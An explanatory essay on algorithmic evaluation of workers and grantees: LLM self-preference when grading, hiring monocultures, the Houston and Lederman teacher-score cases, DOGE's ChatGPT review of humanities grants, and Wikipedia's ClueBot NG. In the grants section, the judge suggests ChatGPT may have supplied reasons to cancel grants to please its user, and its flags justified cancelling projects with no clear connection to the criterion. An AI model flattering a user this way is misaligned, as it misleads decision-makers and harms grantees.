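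Employers can reduce the preference for model-written text. When Xu and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written a summary, its preference for its own summaries fell from 82 points to 61. Combining its vote with those of two much smaller models that hardly favoured their own writing cut the preference to 30. But the two small models can outvote the large one, so an employer would need to check that the panel still identifies good applications.

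### Writing for the evaluator

Employees can start writing for a model without knowing its preferences. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people in the United States to write captions for 20 photographs. They told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. Both groups had the same criteria (interesting, effortful and accurate) and earned a $1 bonus for each caption in the top 30%.

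People who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions (an average of 251 characters, compared with 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). At a given length, their captions were worse, whether humans or a model graded them. Because the captions were also longer, they were not necessarily worse overall. These people were also nearly twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere, but this does not explain the lower quality, because pasted captions tended to be better.

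The experiment lasted little more than an hour, and the participants received no marks to learn from. They acted on guesses about what ChatGPT would rate highly, much as Rahman's freelancers did with their secret score. Employees who had received marks for a year could adapt much more precisely. Employers may accept the side effects because of the savings. Grading all the captions by model cost $11.67 plus a day's programming, while the human graders cost $6,480.

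An employee could adapt by running a report through the model that will mark it. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this by having models polish people's existing summaries instead of writing new ones. Most models still preferred the version they had polished, though generally by less than when they had written the whole summary. If everyone in a department polishes reports this way, the reports will grow more alike and a manager will learn less from them about who wrote them. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com, a freelance site, by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread use of AI made written applications so uninformative that the site's high-ability workers were hired 19% less often.

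Employees can also adapt the opinions they express. If a model marks down people who stress human oversight, an employee who spends every Friday checking the chatbot's figures has a reason to leave that out of her self-assessment. She may keep checking, but her employer will no longer know about it. The telecoms account managers hid information in a similar way when they entered one-euro leads.

Human evaluators, by contrast, can discourage employees from relying on AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers ranked other workers from profiles showing their accuracy and reliance on AI. The evaluators were paid to predict who would do best in a second job, and nearly all of those whose rankings showed a clear pattern marked people down for relying on AI. Some preferred a worker who was ten percentage points less accurate but used AI less. An employee judged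 by both a manager and software may therefore have reason to use AI heavily and keep quiet about it.

There is less evidence from ordinary jobs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research by Aaltonen and Stelmaszak on knowledge workers who are aware their work leaves data behind. Those who care how the data represent them change how they work to shape that data. This makes it likely that employees adapt to language models too, but it does not show how much they adapt or whether their work suffers.

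### Many employers using the same model

A worker who dislikes one employer's standard can usually try another employer, but that helps less if both use the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, whom one company after another turned down for a job. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and marked him down for it.

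*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how often this happens. It uses records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games measuring traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not veto the research. For each client, it trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in its database. The employer mainly set the standard by choosing those employees, so applicants did well if they played like them.

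The researchers found 42 models that were each used by more than one employer, so some companies judged applicants by the same standard. The few applicants who were scored twice by the same model got the same score both times. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so different models often scored the same data.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% received no recommendation for any of them. If applicants had been rejected independently for each position at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Even among people who applied for ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. In their own comparison, which used the actual rejection rate for each position, the researchers also found more people with no recommendation than chance would produce.

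Separate human recruiters would also tend to agree more often than chance predicts, however, because some applicants are weaker than others. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier study that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US firms and found almost exactly the pattern of rejections that independent decisions would produce. But its designers had made the applications equally appealing, which removed the main reason for recruiters to agree.

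A simulation with the real models gives better grounds for concern. The researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 pymetrics models, and every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them, yet many had received no recommendation for the positions they actually applied for. An applicant would have to apply for about 25 positions to bring the risk of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

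Employers that choose different language models may still get similar judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. The same pattern appeared when 20 models rated how well CVs fitted jobs.

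Errors that models share can also go unnoticed inside one organisation. If an employee uses a model to write a report and the model makes a mistake, a second model that makes the same mistake will mark the report as correct. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated weaker models for this reason. An employer that buys its evaluator from a different vendor therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

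Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all 20 used the same model, they would interview the same people, and the other 75% would get no interviews. When each firm picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got no interviews. If the firms chose applicants at random instead, the figure would be about 0.3%. Some of the agreement between firms is useful, since some applicants do not fit the job.

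A shared model also had advantages in their simulation of a whole job market. Each firm had one vacancy and each applicant could take one job, so sharing a model changed who was hired but not how many. Successful applicants received more offers and got jobs they liked better. People who could send only a few applications were also at less of a disadvantage to those who sent many. The firms did worse, because they hired fewer of the applicants whom human raters considered best. The benefits to successful applicants do little for the people a model rejects, which is especially troubling if it rejects them for a poor reason.

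Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked for the source of this agreement in how developers train models. They took ten models from different companies and compared the version of each after its first stage of training with the finished version. The models chose between two synthetic candidates for jobs in 76 occupations. A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually chose the rival. If the models had chosen at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded, and if they had always agreed, about half.

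The later training raised the figure from 5.6% to 17.3%. Most of the increase was probably an improvement, because the finished models gave more weight to skills, degrees and previous jobs. But eight of the ten models also became less favourable to older applicants. The finished models excluded 20.1% of older candidates and 14.5% of younger ones, even though the researchers had varied age separately from qualifications. An employer who switched from one of these eight models to another would probably keep the bias.

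The candidates were short synthetic profiles and the models were fairly small and free to download, so the percentages may not carry over to real hiring. Even so, an employer that tests only its own model cannot tell whether the people it rejects are also rejected everywhere else. Bone and colleagues want regulators to run a standard test to show how often different employers' models reject the same people.

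## Court challenges: Houston's teachers and the humanities grants judged by ChatGPT

Regulators would need access to employers' models to run the test that Bone and colleagues want. In the United States, some people have found out how an evaluator judged them by suing the public body that used it. In Houston and New York, teachers challenged ratings based on statistical models of their pupils' test results. In a more recent case, scholars and museums lost federal grants after government staff asked ChatGPT about short descriptions of their projects.

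### From pupils' tests to a teacher's rating

A value-added model estimates how much a teacher has contributed to her pupils' learning. It compares her pupils' growth, meaning how much their test results have changed since earlier tests, with the growth of other pupils. It uses growth because current results alone would favour teachers whose pupils were already ahead.

Houston's school district began using such a model in the 2011–12 school year. It licensed the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, or EVAAS, from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas outlined the method in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). SAS's software produced a raw score by comparing the average growth of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average for the same grade or course. The next step was to divide that score by its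 standard error, which measures how far it is likely to be off by chance:

teacher gain index = raw score / standard error

The index determined which of five ratings a teacher received.

| Teacher gain index | Rating |
|---|---|
| 2 or more | Well above |
| 1 to just under 2 | Above |
| −1 to just under 1 | No detectable difference |
| −2 to just under −1 | Below |
| Less than −2 | Well below |

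Suppose a teacher's raw score is −3. With a standard error of 1.4, her index is −2.14 and her rating is "well below". With a standard error of 1.6, which she might have if her class were smaller, her index is −1.88 and her rating is only "below". Luck also produces some low ratings. If 1,000 teachers were all exactly average and the errors were normally distributed, about 136 of them would still be rated "below" and 23 "well below".

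Pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal from 2012 to 2014, and 30% in 2014–15. Ratings of teaching practice and professional conduct made up the rest. In 2012, the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether the district met it. The share of these teachers who left rose from 20.3% to 25% over three years, far short of the 85% needed to meet the goal.

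The union said the district also made principals align their ratings of classroom teaching with the value-added scores. The district denied this, and the court did not settle the point. If the union was right, a principal who saw a low-scoring teacher give excellent lessons could not easily say so in the teacher's appraisal, and the classroom rating was no longer an independent check on the score.

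### Why teachers could not check their scores

Houston's teachers knew more about how they were evaluated than the freelancers Rahman studied did. They knew that the system measured growth in their students' test results and that they could lose their jobs over a low score. But they had no way to find out whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly.

SAS treated its algorithms and code as trade secrets and withheld them from both the district and the teachers. The district did not verify the scores it bought, or pay anyone else to. It gave each teacher a general description of the method, a list of the pupils linked to her and the share of their teaching that it attributed to her. The district conceded that nobody could recalculate a score from this information. The teachers' expert witness saw much more of the code than a teacher could, but he could not reproduce the scores either.

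A score could be wrong because of a data-entry mistake or a fault in the code. The district accepted that mistakes happened, but it would not correct an individual teacher's score. It said SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which would cost money and might change every other teacher's result. The court was troubled by this "house-of-cards fragility". Since each score depended on the others, a teacher would have needed the data behind all of them to be sure her own was right.

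### What the Houston court decided

The Houston Federation of Teachers, a union, sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). Its main argument relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids states to take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law. A job can count as property in this sense. Houston teachers had a protected interest in keeping their jobs if the district could dismiss them only for good cause, and teachers on fixed-term contracts had one until the term ended. Before dismissing such a teacher, the district had to explain its reasons in enough detail for her to show any error.

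The court relied on an earlier case in which an appeals court overturned the dismissals of two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after drug tests, because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. The controllers had heard how the laboratory generally worked and could question its director, but the appeals court found this insufficient. Houston's teachers likewise had a general description of the method but no way to test the result. The court thought the teachers' case was stronger in one respect, because experts agree on how to detect drugs in urine but disagree about how to measure good teaching.

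The district replied that the score was only one factor, which an officer hearing a dismissal case could disregard. The court answered that it "beggars belief" that an officer would freely ignore the number the district used to define an ineffective teacher. A right to a human decision gave these teachers little protection, because the person deciding could not check the score and worked for a district that had set a target for removing teachers with low scores.

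The district also argued that the teachers could not use the Constitution to force SAS to reveal its trade secrets. The court agreed, but said that the secrets did not entitle the district to violate its employees' rights. If a public employer bases dismissals on a secret algorithm that teachers cannot check, the remedy is to overturn the policy without making the company disclose its secrets.

The teachers lost their other arguments. They said that the scores were volatile, conflicted with other measures of good teaching and were biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes. But for this claim the Constitution requires only that a policy be rationally connected to a legitimate aim, and one of the teachers' own experts had accepted that the scores correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The court concluded that governments may use "blunt tools". It also rejected claims that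 the system was too vague and that it denied teachers equal protection.

An earlier Tennessee ruling, which the Texas court discussed, shows how easy this test is to pass. The judge accepted ratings with a 68% confidence level because a civil trial requires only 51% certainty. These percentages measure different things. A 68% confidence level means that about a third of exactly average teachers will be labelled above or below average. It doesn't measure what share of the teachers labelled below average deserve that label.

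The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas therefore supported the teachers' right to check the arithmetic, but not a right to a good measure of teaching. The court refused to dismiss the due process claim, which could then have gone to trial, but the two sides settled in October 2017. The district agreed to stop using the method and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017).

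The district had already dropped its contract with SAS in 2016, so the settlement mainly stopped it from going back. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement would in practice end dismissals over value-added scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. Daniel Santos, one of the nine teachers, had won awards for his teaching but was rated ineffective. The settlement did not require SAS to explain his score, and it did not bind any other district.

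### Sheri Lederman's one point out of twenty

Sheri Lederman, a New York teacher, got her score thrown out by a different route. She had taught in Great Neck, on Long Island, since 1997. In 2012–13, the state's growth model gave her 14 points out of 20, or "effective". A year later it gave her 1 point, or "ineffective", although her pupils' results had hardly changed. In the first year, 68.75% met the state's standard in both English and maths. In the second, 61.1% met it in English and 72.2% in maths, about twice the state average. She had no procedure for appealing the score, so she went to court.

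The state replied that Lederman was confusing achievement with growth. Pupils can be well above the standard and still make less progress than similar pupils elsewhere, and the state said that 26 of her 32 pupils had done so. McDonough (2016), in *Matter of Lederman v King*, accepted that the two differ. But growth is hard to measure in pupils near the top of the scale. One of Lederman's pupils had a maths score of 394, in the top percentile, and the model predicted 399 for the following year. The pupil got 64 questions right and two wrong, which gave a score of 377. Lederman received 27 points out of 100 for this pupil's growth.

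The state also fixed the share of teachers in each category in advance.

| Category | Share of teachers |
|---|---|
| Highly effective | 7% |
| Effective | 77% |
| Developing | 9% |
| Ineffective | 7% |

Even if every class in the state had improved, 7% of teachers would still have been rated "ineffective". McDonough, a state judge, found this the most telling flaw. He also cited Lederman's small class, evidence of bias against teachers with very strong or very weak pupils, and the unexplained fall in her score from 14 points to 1. The fifths that Rilke and Sliwka gave their language model had the same drawback as the fixed 7%.

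The state's best evidence came from an economist at the company that built the model. He picked the 100 teachers whose pupils had most resembled Lederman's in earlier tests, and found that only three were rated "ineffective", compared with 7% of teachers across the state. This counts against the idea that the model was bound to give low ratings to teachers with strong classes. McDonough thought the comparison lacked detail. It also didn't explain why one teacher's score had dropped 13 points between two similar classes.

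In May 2016, McDonough annulled Lederman's score as "arbitrary and capricious", a test in state law for official decisions that have no sound basis in reason or fact. He did not rule on the model itself because he considered that part of the case moot: the state had already suspended the model's use in teachers' evaluations for four years and created an appeal procedure. Education Week (2016) reported that this was apparently the first time a court had sided with a teacher in a dispute over evaluation methods, but noted that the ruling's reach was limited.

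Lederman won without access to the full calculation. She showed that similar results had earned her two very different scores, and the state could not explain why. People rated by a language model could try the same approach if they kept their work and scores from year to year.

### Asking ChatGPT about humanities grants

The third case involved grantees rather than employees. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, pays for research, books, museum projects and archives. Expert panels, agency staff and an advisory council normally review each application before the agency's head decides. In April 2025, the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants that had been through this process, worth over $100 million.

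Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, ran the cancellations. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had set up to cut spending. Neither had experience running grant programmes or judging work in the humanities, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff had already rated grants as having a high, medium, low or no connection to DEI and related subjects.

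Fox used ChatGPT to look for a connection to DEI in grants that the staff had marked as having none. He gave it each project's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to respond "factually" in less than 120 characters, beginning with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

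*DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum's HVAC* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports, from court filings, that ChatGPT assessed 1,163 grants and flagged 1,057, or 91%. One was a grant to the High Point Museum in North Carolina to replace its ageing heating, ventilation and air-conditioning system. ChatGPT flagged it on the grounds that better preservation conditions fitted "the goal of providing greater access to diverse audiences". The museum had already started the work and recovered about 70% of the money under the grant's termination clause.

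Another flagged project, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry got American cities to rewrite their building and waste rules. ChatGPT again answered yes. Its explanation summarised the industry's influence on local officials and ended with the tag "#DEI", but gave no connection between that influence and DEI.

The wording of the prompt partly explains these answers. "At all" sets a very low threshold, since almost any museum hopes to reach more people and almost any history concerns some group. A yes-or-no answer also leaves no room for a weak connection, which the NEH's own staff could have marked as "low". And because a language model writes its reply a piece at a time, ChatGPT had to write "Yes" or "No" before the explanation. Unless the model worked through the question before replying, the explanation could justify the answer but could not have helped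 to produce it.

Small differences in wording also seem to have mattered. Rogelberg found 11 grants for heating and air-conditioning equipment in the spreadsheet, and ChatGPT flagged only two. One of those two was for a Vermont museum's project to improve its building in response to climate change.

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Nobody tested this possibility. DOGE could have done so by running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and without the words "at all", and counting how many answers changed.

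### How much the answers mattered

ChatGPT's answers may have mattered less than the publicity suggests. It did not flag 106 of the grants it assessed, but DOGE kept only 42, so at least 64 lost their funding without a "Yes" from ChatGPT. Cavanaugh sent the agency's leaders a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants on the day he and Fox first met them. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate".

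Sasha Senderovich, a scholar who lost part of a grant to translate Jewish fiction from the Soviet Union, made a similar point in The Forward's *Lawsuit says DOGE used ChatGPT to flag Jewish-themed humanities grants as 'DEI'*. He thought it somewhat misleading to focus on what DOGE typed into ChatGPT, because the final list included many projects that nobody had flagged. On this view, DOGE mostly used ChatGPT to justify cancellations it wanted anyway.

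The reasons still had an effect. Fox put them in the spreadsheets he gave to McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald objected to some of them and wrote to Fox that a project should continue where the stated reason showed no DEI component. But he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. McDonald knew enough to see that some of the answers made no sense, but in practice he had no power to act on it.

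### How discovery exposed the prompt

The letters that ended the grants did not mention ChatGPT, so recipients could not tell from them that a language model had assessed their projects, or what it had answered. One version gave every recipient the same explanation, that the grant no longer met the agency's needs and priorities and that the agency was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. DOGE staff sent the letters and typed McDonald's signature.

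The details came out through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Three scholarly associations sued in May 2025, and the Authors Guild and several writers and academics brought a second case. The government first produced 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, but none explained who had chosen the grants or how. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that this record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it.

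The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. They included the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers and a list of search terms Fox had used before turning to ChatGPT, such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay". Fox had put some of the results under the heading "Craziest Grants". He and Cavanaugh testified on video in January 2026 (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026).

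Discovery changed the result of the case as well as what the public knew. In 2025, before seeing this evidence, McMahon thought the plaintiffs would probably win on free speech but had not yet shown that they were likely to win on their claim that DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants. After reading McDonald's email and the testimony, she decided that claim in their favour too.

The plaintiffs had national organisations behind them and still took ten months from the first lawsuit to make the prompt public. One writer with a $60,000 grant would have struggled to pay for the case alone. The evidence also survived partly by luck. Fox had kept ChatGPT's answers in a spreadsheet, but the lead plaintiff, the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), says that DOGE and NEH staff also discussed the cuts in self-deleting Signal messages.

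### The ruling and the government's defence

On 7 May 2026, McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. The government had violated the First Amendment by cancelling grants because of the viewpoints it associated with them. It had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose which ones to cancel. And DOGE had no legal power to cancel the agency's grants. The order covered everyone whose grant the government had cancelled in this way. It required the government to withdraw the termination letters and permanently barred it from enforcing them, according to *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process*, a summary by the law firm Liebert Cassidy Whitmore.

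McMahon had the power to set the cancellations aside, but her ruling did not directly order the government to pay. She noted that grantees who want a court to enforce payment might need to sue separately in the Court of Federal Claims.

The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the President's orders and reducing spending, and that any judgement about viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the court, McMahon compared the second argument to the excuse of a television comedian's character, "The devil made me do it", and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument". DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and chosen the criterion, and nobody had properly reviewed the answers.

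Fox's testimony makes the government's argument harder to accept, because he and ChatGPT applied much the same standard to one project. ChatGPT had flagged the project, which was about violence against women during the Holocaust. According to The Forward, Fox testified that this was correct because the project focused on Jewish culture and the voices of women within it. He said he counted any grant about a particular minority group as DEI.

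The air-conditioning grant is different, since it is hard to believe that anyone at DOGE objected to keeping museum collections at a steady temperature. The standard applied to it combined the target in the President's orders, the low threshold in Fox's prompt, and the meaning that ChatGPT's training gave to "DEI". Under McMahon's reasoning, the government is responsible for the whole result because it chose to act on ChatGPT's answers. If she had accepted the government's defence, an organisation could have escaped responsibility for a standard by leaving a word undefined.

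The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit was still considering the case in mid-November 2026. One issue on appeal is whether the cancellations violated equal protection, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*. The centre, a legal advocacy group, points out that DOGE searched for words such as "LGBTQ" and "immigrant" but not for "white" or "heterosexual".

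### A secret formula and an undefined prompt

The two federal courts had very different evidence in front of them.

| | Houston's value-added scores | The humanities grants |
|---|---|---|
| What people knew before suing | The criterion and the general method | Only the general reasons in a standard letter |
| What the court could inspect | The ratings, the district's policies and an outline of the method | The prompt, the project descriptions, ChatGPT's answers and the staff's testimony |
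| What remained hidden | SAS's code and much of the data | How ChatGPT understood "DEI" |
| Why the court objected | Teachers could not check the calculation | The criterion was unlawful, and DOGE had no authority to apply it |

With SAS's code and all the data, an expert could in principle have recalculated a teacher's score and found any mistake. Fox's prompt is short enough for anyone to read, but a grantee can't learn from it why ChatGPT answered yes. Running the prompt again might not help, because chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, and companies often replace the models behind them.

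McMahon could read the prompt, compare the descriptions with the answers, and see that people had selected grants on grounds the Constitution forbids. She did not need to know how ChatGPT worked. If Fox had asked whether each project was "well planned", again without defining the term, the answers might have been just as erratic. But the free speech and equal protection claims would have been much weaker, and the Houston ruling suggests that a court would tolerate a crude measure of quality. The plaintiffs would then have had to rely mainly on their argument that DOGE had no authority.

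The Houston decision may be more useful to public employees who are scored by a language model. If a school district dismissed a teacher because a model gave her lesson plans 2 out of 5, she could argue that due process entitles her to test the result for herself. The district would have to give her the rubric, the lesson plans and access to the same version of the model. If ten runs produced scores ranging from 2 to 4, she would have good evidence that the original score was unreliable. No court in these cases considered such a claim, but it follows the reasoning about the air traffic controllers fairly closely.

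### Why private employees may not have these claims

Most people who receive scores at work could not have brought any of these cases. The First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments restrict governments, and a private company is generally free to prefer some viewpoints to others when it judges its staff. Lederman's claim was also a type that people bring against public officials. The argument about DOGE's authority depended on a law that gave somebody else the power to award grants.

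Due process has a second limit. It protected Houston's teachers because they had a legal right to keep their jobs, at least until their contracts ended. Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means their employers can dismiss them without giving a reason. Even if the Fourteenth Amendment applied to private employers, many of these workers would have no property interest in their jobs for it to protect.

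The same software can therefore be open to challenge in one workplace and not in another. SAS was a private company, but its trade secrets could not protect Houston's policy from challenge because the employer was a public body. If a private school bought the same scores and dismissed a teacher over them, she would need a different kind of claim. She might argue that the school had broken her contract or a union agreement, or that the scores discriminated by race, sex or age in breach of employment law.

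Discovery is available in those cases too, so a private employer may have to hand over its prompts and scores. But an employee first needs grounds for a claim, which are hard to find if she does not know that a model assessed her work. European law lets some workers request information about such decisions without suing, and New York City requires employers to publish audits of certain hiring tools.

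The employer also needs to have kept the evidence. If a manager uses a personal account to ask a public chatbot for a rating and then deletes the conversation, the company may have no copy of the prompt to hand over.

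## Wikipedia's anti-vandalism bot and the editors who could appeal

ClueBot NG is a program that finds and removes vandalism on Wikipedia. Unlike the scholars who lost their humanities grants, who had to sue before they could read the prompt, Wikipedia's volunteer editors could watch the program work, argue with its developers in public and get its settings changed within weeks.

Nadine Ostern, Jason Thatcher and three colleagues studied the bot's 2010 introduction for an article published in MIS Quarterly in January 2026. They analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders. According to Leeds School of Business' *The rise of the bot boss*, contributors objected, and the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. Thatcher calls the process "a bot-human-bot negotiation" and thinks employers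 should give their staff a similar chance to correct software that judges them.

### How the bot judges an edit

ClueBot NG scores each change to an article by how much it resembles vandalism, such as spam, profanity or deliberate falsehoods. If the score is above a threshold, the bot makes a few more checks, then reverts the edit, restoring the previous version, and leaves the editor a warning. All this can take a few seconds.

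The score comes from a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Its examples were edits that people had already sorted into vandalism and legitimate work, so the bot's standard came from volunteers' judgements. But the bot did not learn their distinction exactly, and it penalised some people for clumsy writing although its job was to catch malice. In Wikipedia's ClueBot NG approval request, *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), the developer Crispy1989 explains that most of the legitimate edits the bot reverted were poor in some way and shared traits with vandalism.

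The developers decided what share of legitimate edits the bot could wrongly revert, then set the threshold to match by testing the bot on a separate set of edits that people had checked. A higher threshold protects more good edits but lets more vandalism through. Leeds School of Business reports that the bot caught about 70% of vandalism at the time. Crispy1989 put the share at over 50% when the bot was allowed to revert 0.25% of legitimate edits. The two figures may describe different thresholds. Both are far above the estimated 5% that the bot's predecessor caught.

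### How editors got the threshold changed

Anyone who wants to run a bot on the English Wikipedia has to request approval on a public page, where other editors can question the plan. A committee of volunteers, the Bot Approvals Group, decides whether the bot may run and can require changes. These requests are routine, and *To Automate or Not?* (2024) analysed 2,155 of them. ClueBot NG was already reverting real edits in a trial while editors debated it, so critics could point to its mistakes. In one case, it undid an editor's repair and restored a vandal's obscenity to an article.

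Editors disagreed about how much say they had. Peter Karlsen, the bot's most persistent critic in the trial discussion, argued that approval required community consensus and that there wasn't any. Crispy1989 replied that only the committee had to agree, because other people often lacked the knowledge to judge automated systems.

Someone whose good edit the bot had reverted could make it again without anyone's permission, because the bot would not revert the same person on the same article twice in one day. Any editor could also report the mistaken revert as a false positive. Volunteers then classified the reported edit, and the developers planned to use the results to train the bot.

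Reporting an error could improve the bot, but the person who reported it did not get an individual answer. Karlsen pointed out that Wikipedia's edit filter, an older tool that blocks some edits before they appear, had a page where every reported error received a response. Crispy1989 said the three people running ClueBot NG had no time to answer each report, and that one of them had two jobs and was studying. The three often could not have explained a mistake anyway, because the neural network does not produce reasons that a person can follow.

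One unregistered editor had not realised from the warning that they could undo the bot's revert. The editor found the reporting procedure "pretty daunting", did not use it, and suspected that most people in that position wouldn't either. Crispy1989 replied that the first warning was friendlier and clearer, but this editor had received a harsher one because of an earlier warning. The earlier warning had also contributed to the mistaken revert, because the bot took it into account when judging the new edit.

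Experienced editors had more effective options. An administrator, a volunteer with extra technical powers, used an emergency switch to stop the bot for about a day. Others pressed the developers to allow fewer mistakes. The developers had first capped mistakes at 0.5% of legitimate edits, then halved the cap early on, once editors agreed that 0.25% was better. Karlsen wanted 0.1%. Crispy1989 at first declined, saying there was no consensus for it and the bot would catch much less vandalism, but on 29 November 2010 raised the threshold to bring the rate down to roughly 0.1%.

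Crispy1989 was not persuaded, and wrote two days later that such changes were a way to avoid more time-consuming debate. The new threshold still applied to everyone who edited Wikipedia, whereas the Amazon workers' tricks never changed the hourly target.

### What an error rate of 0.25% means

A limit of 0.25% allows the bot to revert one legitimate edit in 400. Several editors mistook this for the share of the bot's reverts that were wrong, which is much higher. One editor, Stepheng3, worked out the difference by assuming that 10% of edits were vandalism and that the bot caught 60% of it.

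If 1,000 out of 10,000 edits were vandalism, the bot would correctly revert 600 of them. It would also revert 0.25% of the 9,000 legitimate edits, or about 22. About 3.6% of its reverts, or one in 28, would therefore be wrong. Stepheng3 calculated that at 2,500 reverts a day, the bot would wrongly revert 90 edits.

Under the same assumptions, if the bot catches half of the vandalism, it makes about 22 correct reverts for each wrong one. Some editors defended the bot with a comparison that makes this ratio look like 200 to one. They set one wrong revert in 400 legitimate edits against 200 correct reverts in 400 acts of vandalism, but legitimate edits are far more common than vandalism.

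Lowering the limit to 0.1% reduces the number of people the bot wrongly reverts. A given revert becomes more likely to be correct only if the bot still catches enough vandalism. Crispy1989 said that after the change the bot was more than five times as effective as its predecessor, which implies that it caught at least 25% of vandalism. The table applies Stepheng3's assumptions to 40,000 edits a day, the volume that produces roughly 2,500 reverts.

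| Limit on legitimate edits reverted | Vandalism caught | Correct reverts a day | Wrong reverts a day | Share of reverts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 60% | 2,400 | 90 | 3.6% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 2,400 | 36 | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 1,000 | 36 | 3.5% |

Karlsen argued that if the bot catches much less vandalism, its reverts may be wrong almost as often as before (bottom row). Crispy1989 replied that the share of wrong reverts had fallen too, because the bot's final checks cancelled a smaller proportion of its planned reverts at the higher threshold. One user had looked through more than 100 reverts before finding a mistake. That suggests an error rate of about 1%, but a single mistake is very little to base an estimate on.

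The 0.1% figure was also uncertain. The developers' test set contained 963 legitimate edits, and the bot reverted none of them at the new threshold. If its true error rate had still been 0.25%, it would have had about a 9% chance of reverting none. The result is statistically compatible with any rate up to about 0.3%. An employer that tests an evaluator on a few hundred pieces of work could not confirm such a low limit either.

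Wikipedia is busier now, with about 700,000 non-bot edits to the English edition in one January week, according to a developers' discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where they track their work. That is about 100,000 edits a day. If 10% were vandalism, a bot that wrongly reverted 0.25% of the legitimate edits would make 225 mistakes daily. The developers also estimate a false-positive rate of about 1% for a newer tool, Automoderator. This is not necessarily worse than ClueBot NG's 0.25%, because they approximate it by the percentage of a bot's reverts that other editors later undo, rather than the percentage of legitimate edits the bot reverts. An employer that asks a vendor for an error rate also needs to ask what the rate is a percentage of.

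### Who accepted the errors

No calculation can settle how many correct reverts justify a wrong one. Wikipedia editors debated this openly and the developers adjusted the bot in response, so the developers were not the only ones who shaped its limit on wrong reverts. But most of the editors in the debate were not the people harmed by the bot's mistakes.

Stepheng3 reviewed hundreds of the bot's reverts and found that most of the people whose edits it wrongly reverted were newcomers with fewer than ten edits. Experienced editors know that the bot makes mistakes and how to undo them, but a newcomer whose first contribution disappears after three seconds may never come back. Crispy1989, a developer of the bot, objected that nobody had shown how many newcomers left. He also argued that the bot freed experienced editors to write articles, and that a human patroller might make more mistakes than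 the bot.

Experienced editors therefore got most of the benefit, while newcomers suffered most of the errors and hardly took part in the debate. Stepheng3 and Karlsen spoke up for newcomers, but newcomers themselves had no vote and probably did not know about it. Ostern and Thatcher's study is good evidence that people who know how to appeal can change the software that judges them, but weaker evidence that an appeal procedure protects people who don't.

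A workplace could have the same problem. Long-serving staff might accept a language-model evaluator that saves them time and rarely marks them down, even if it often misjudges new colleagues or people writing in a second language. An overall error rate would not show this, so staff would need separate figures for each group before agreeing to a limit.
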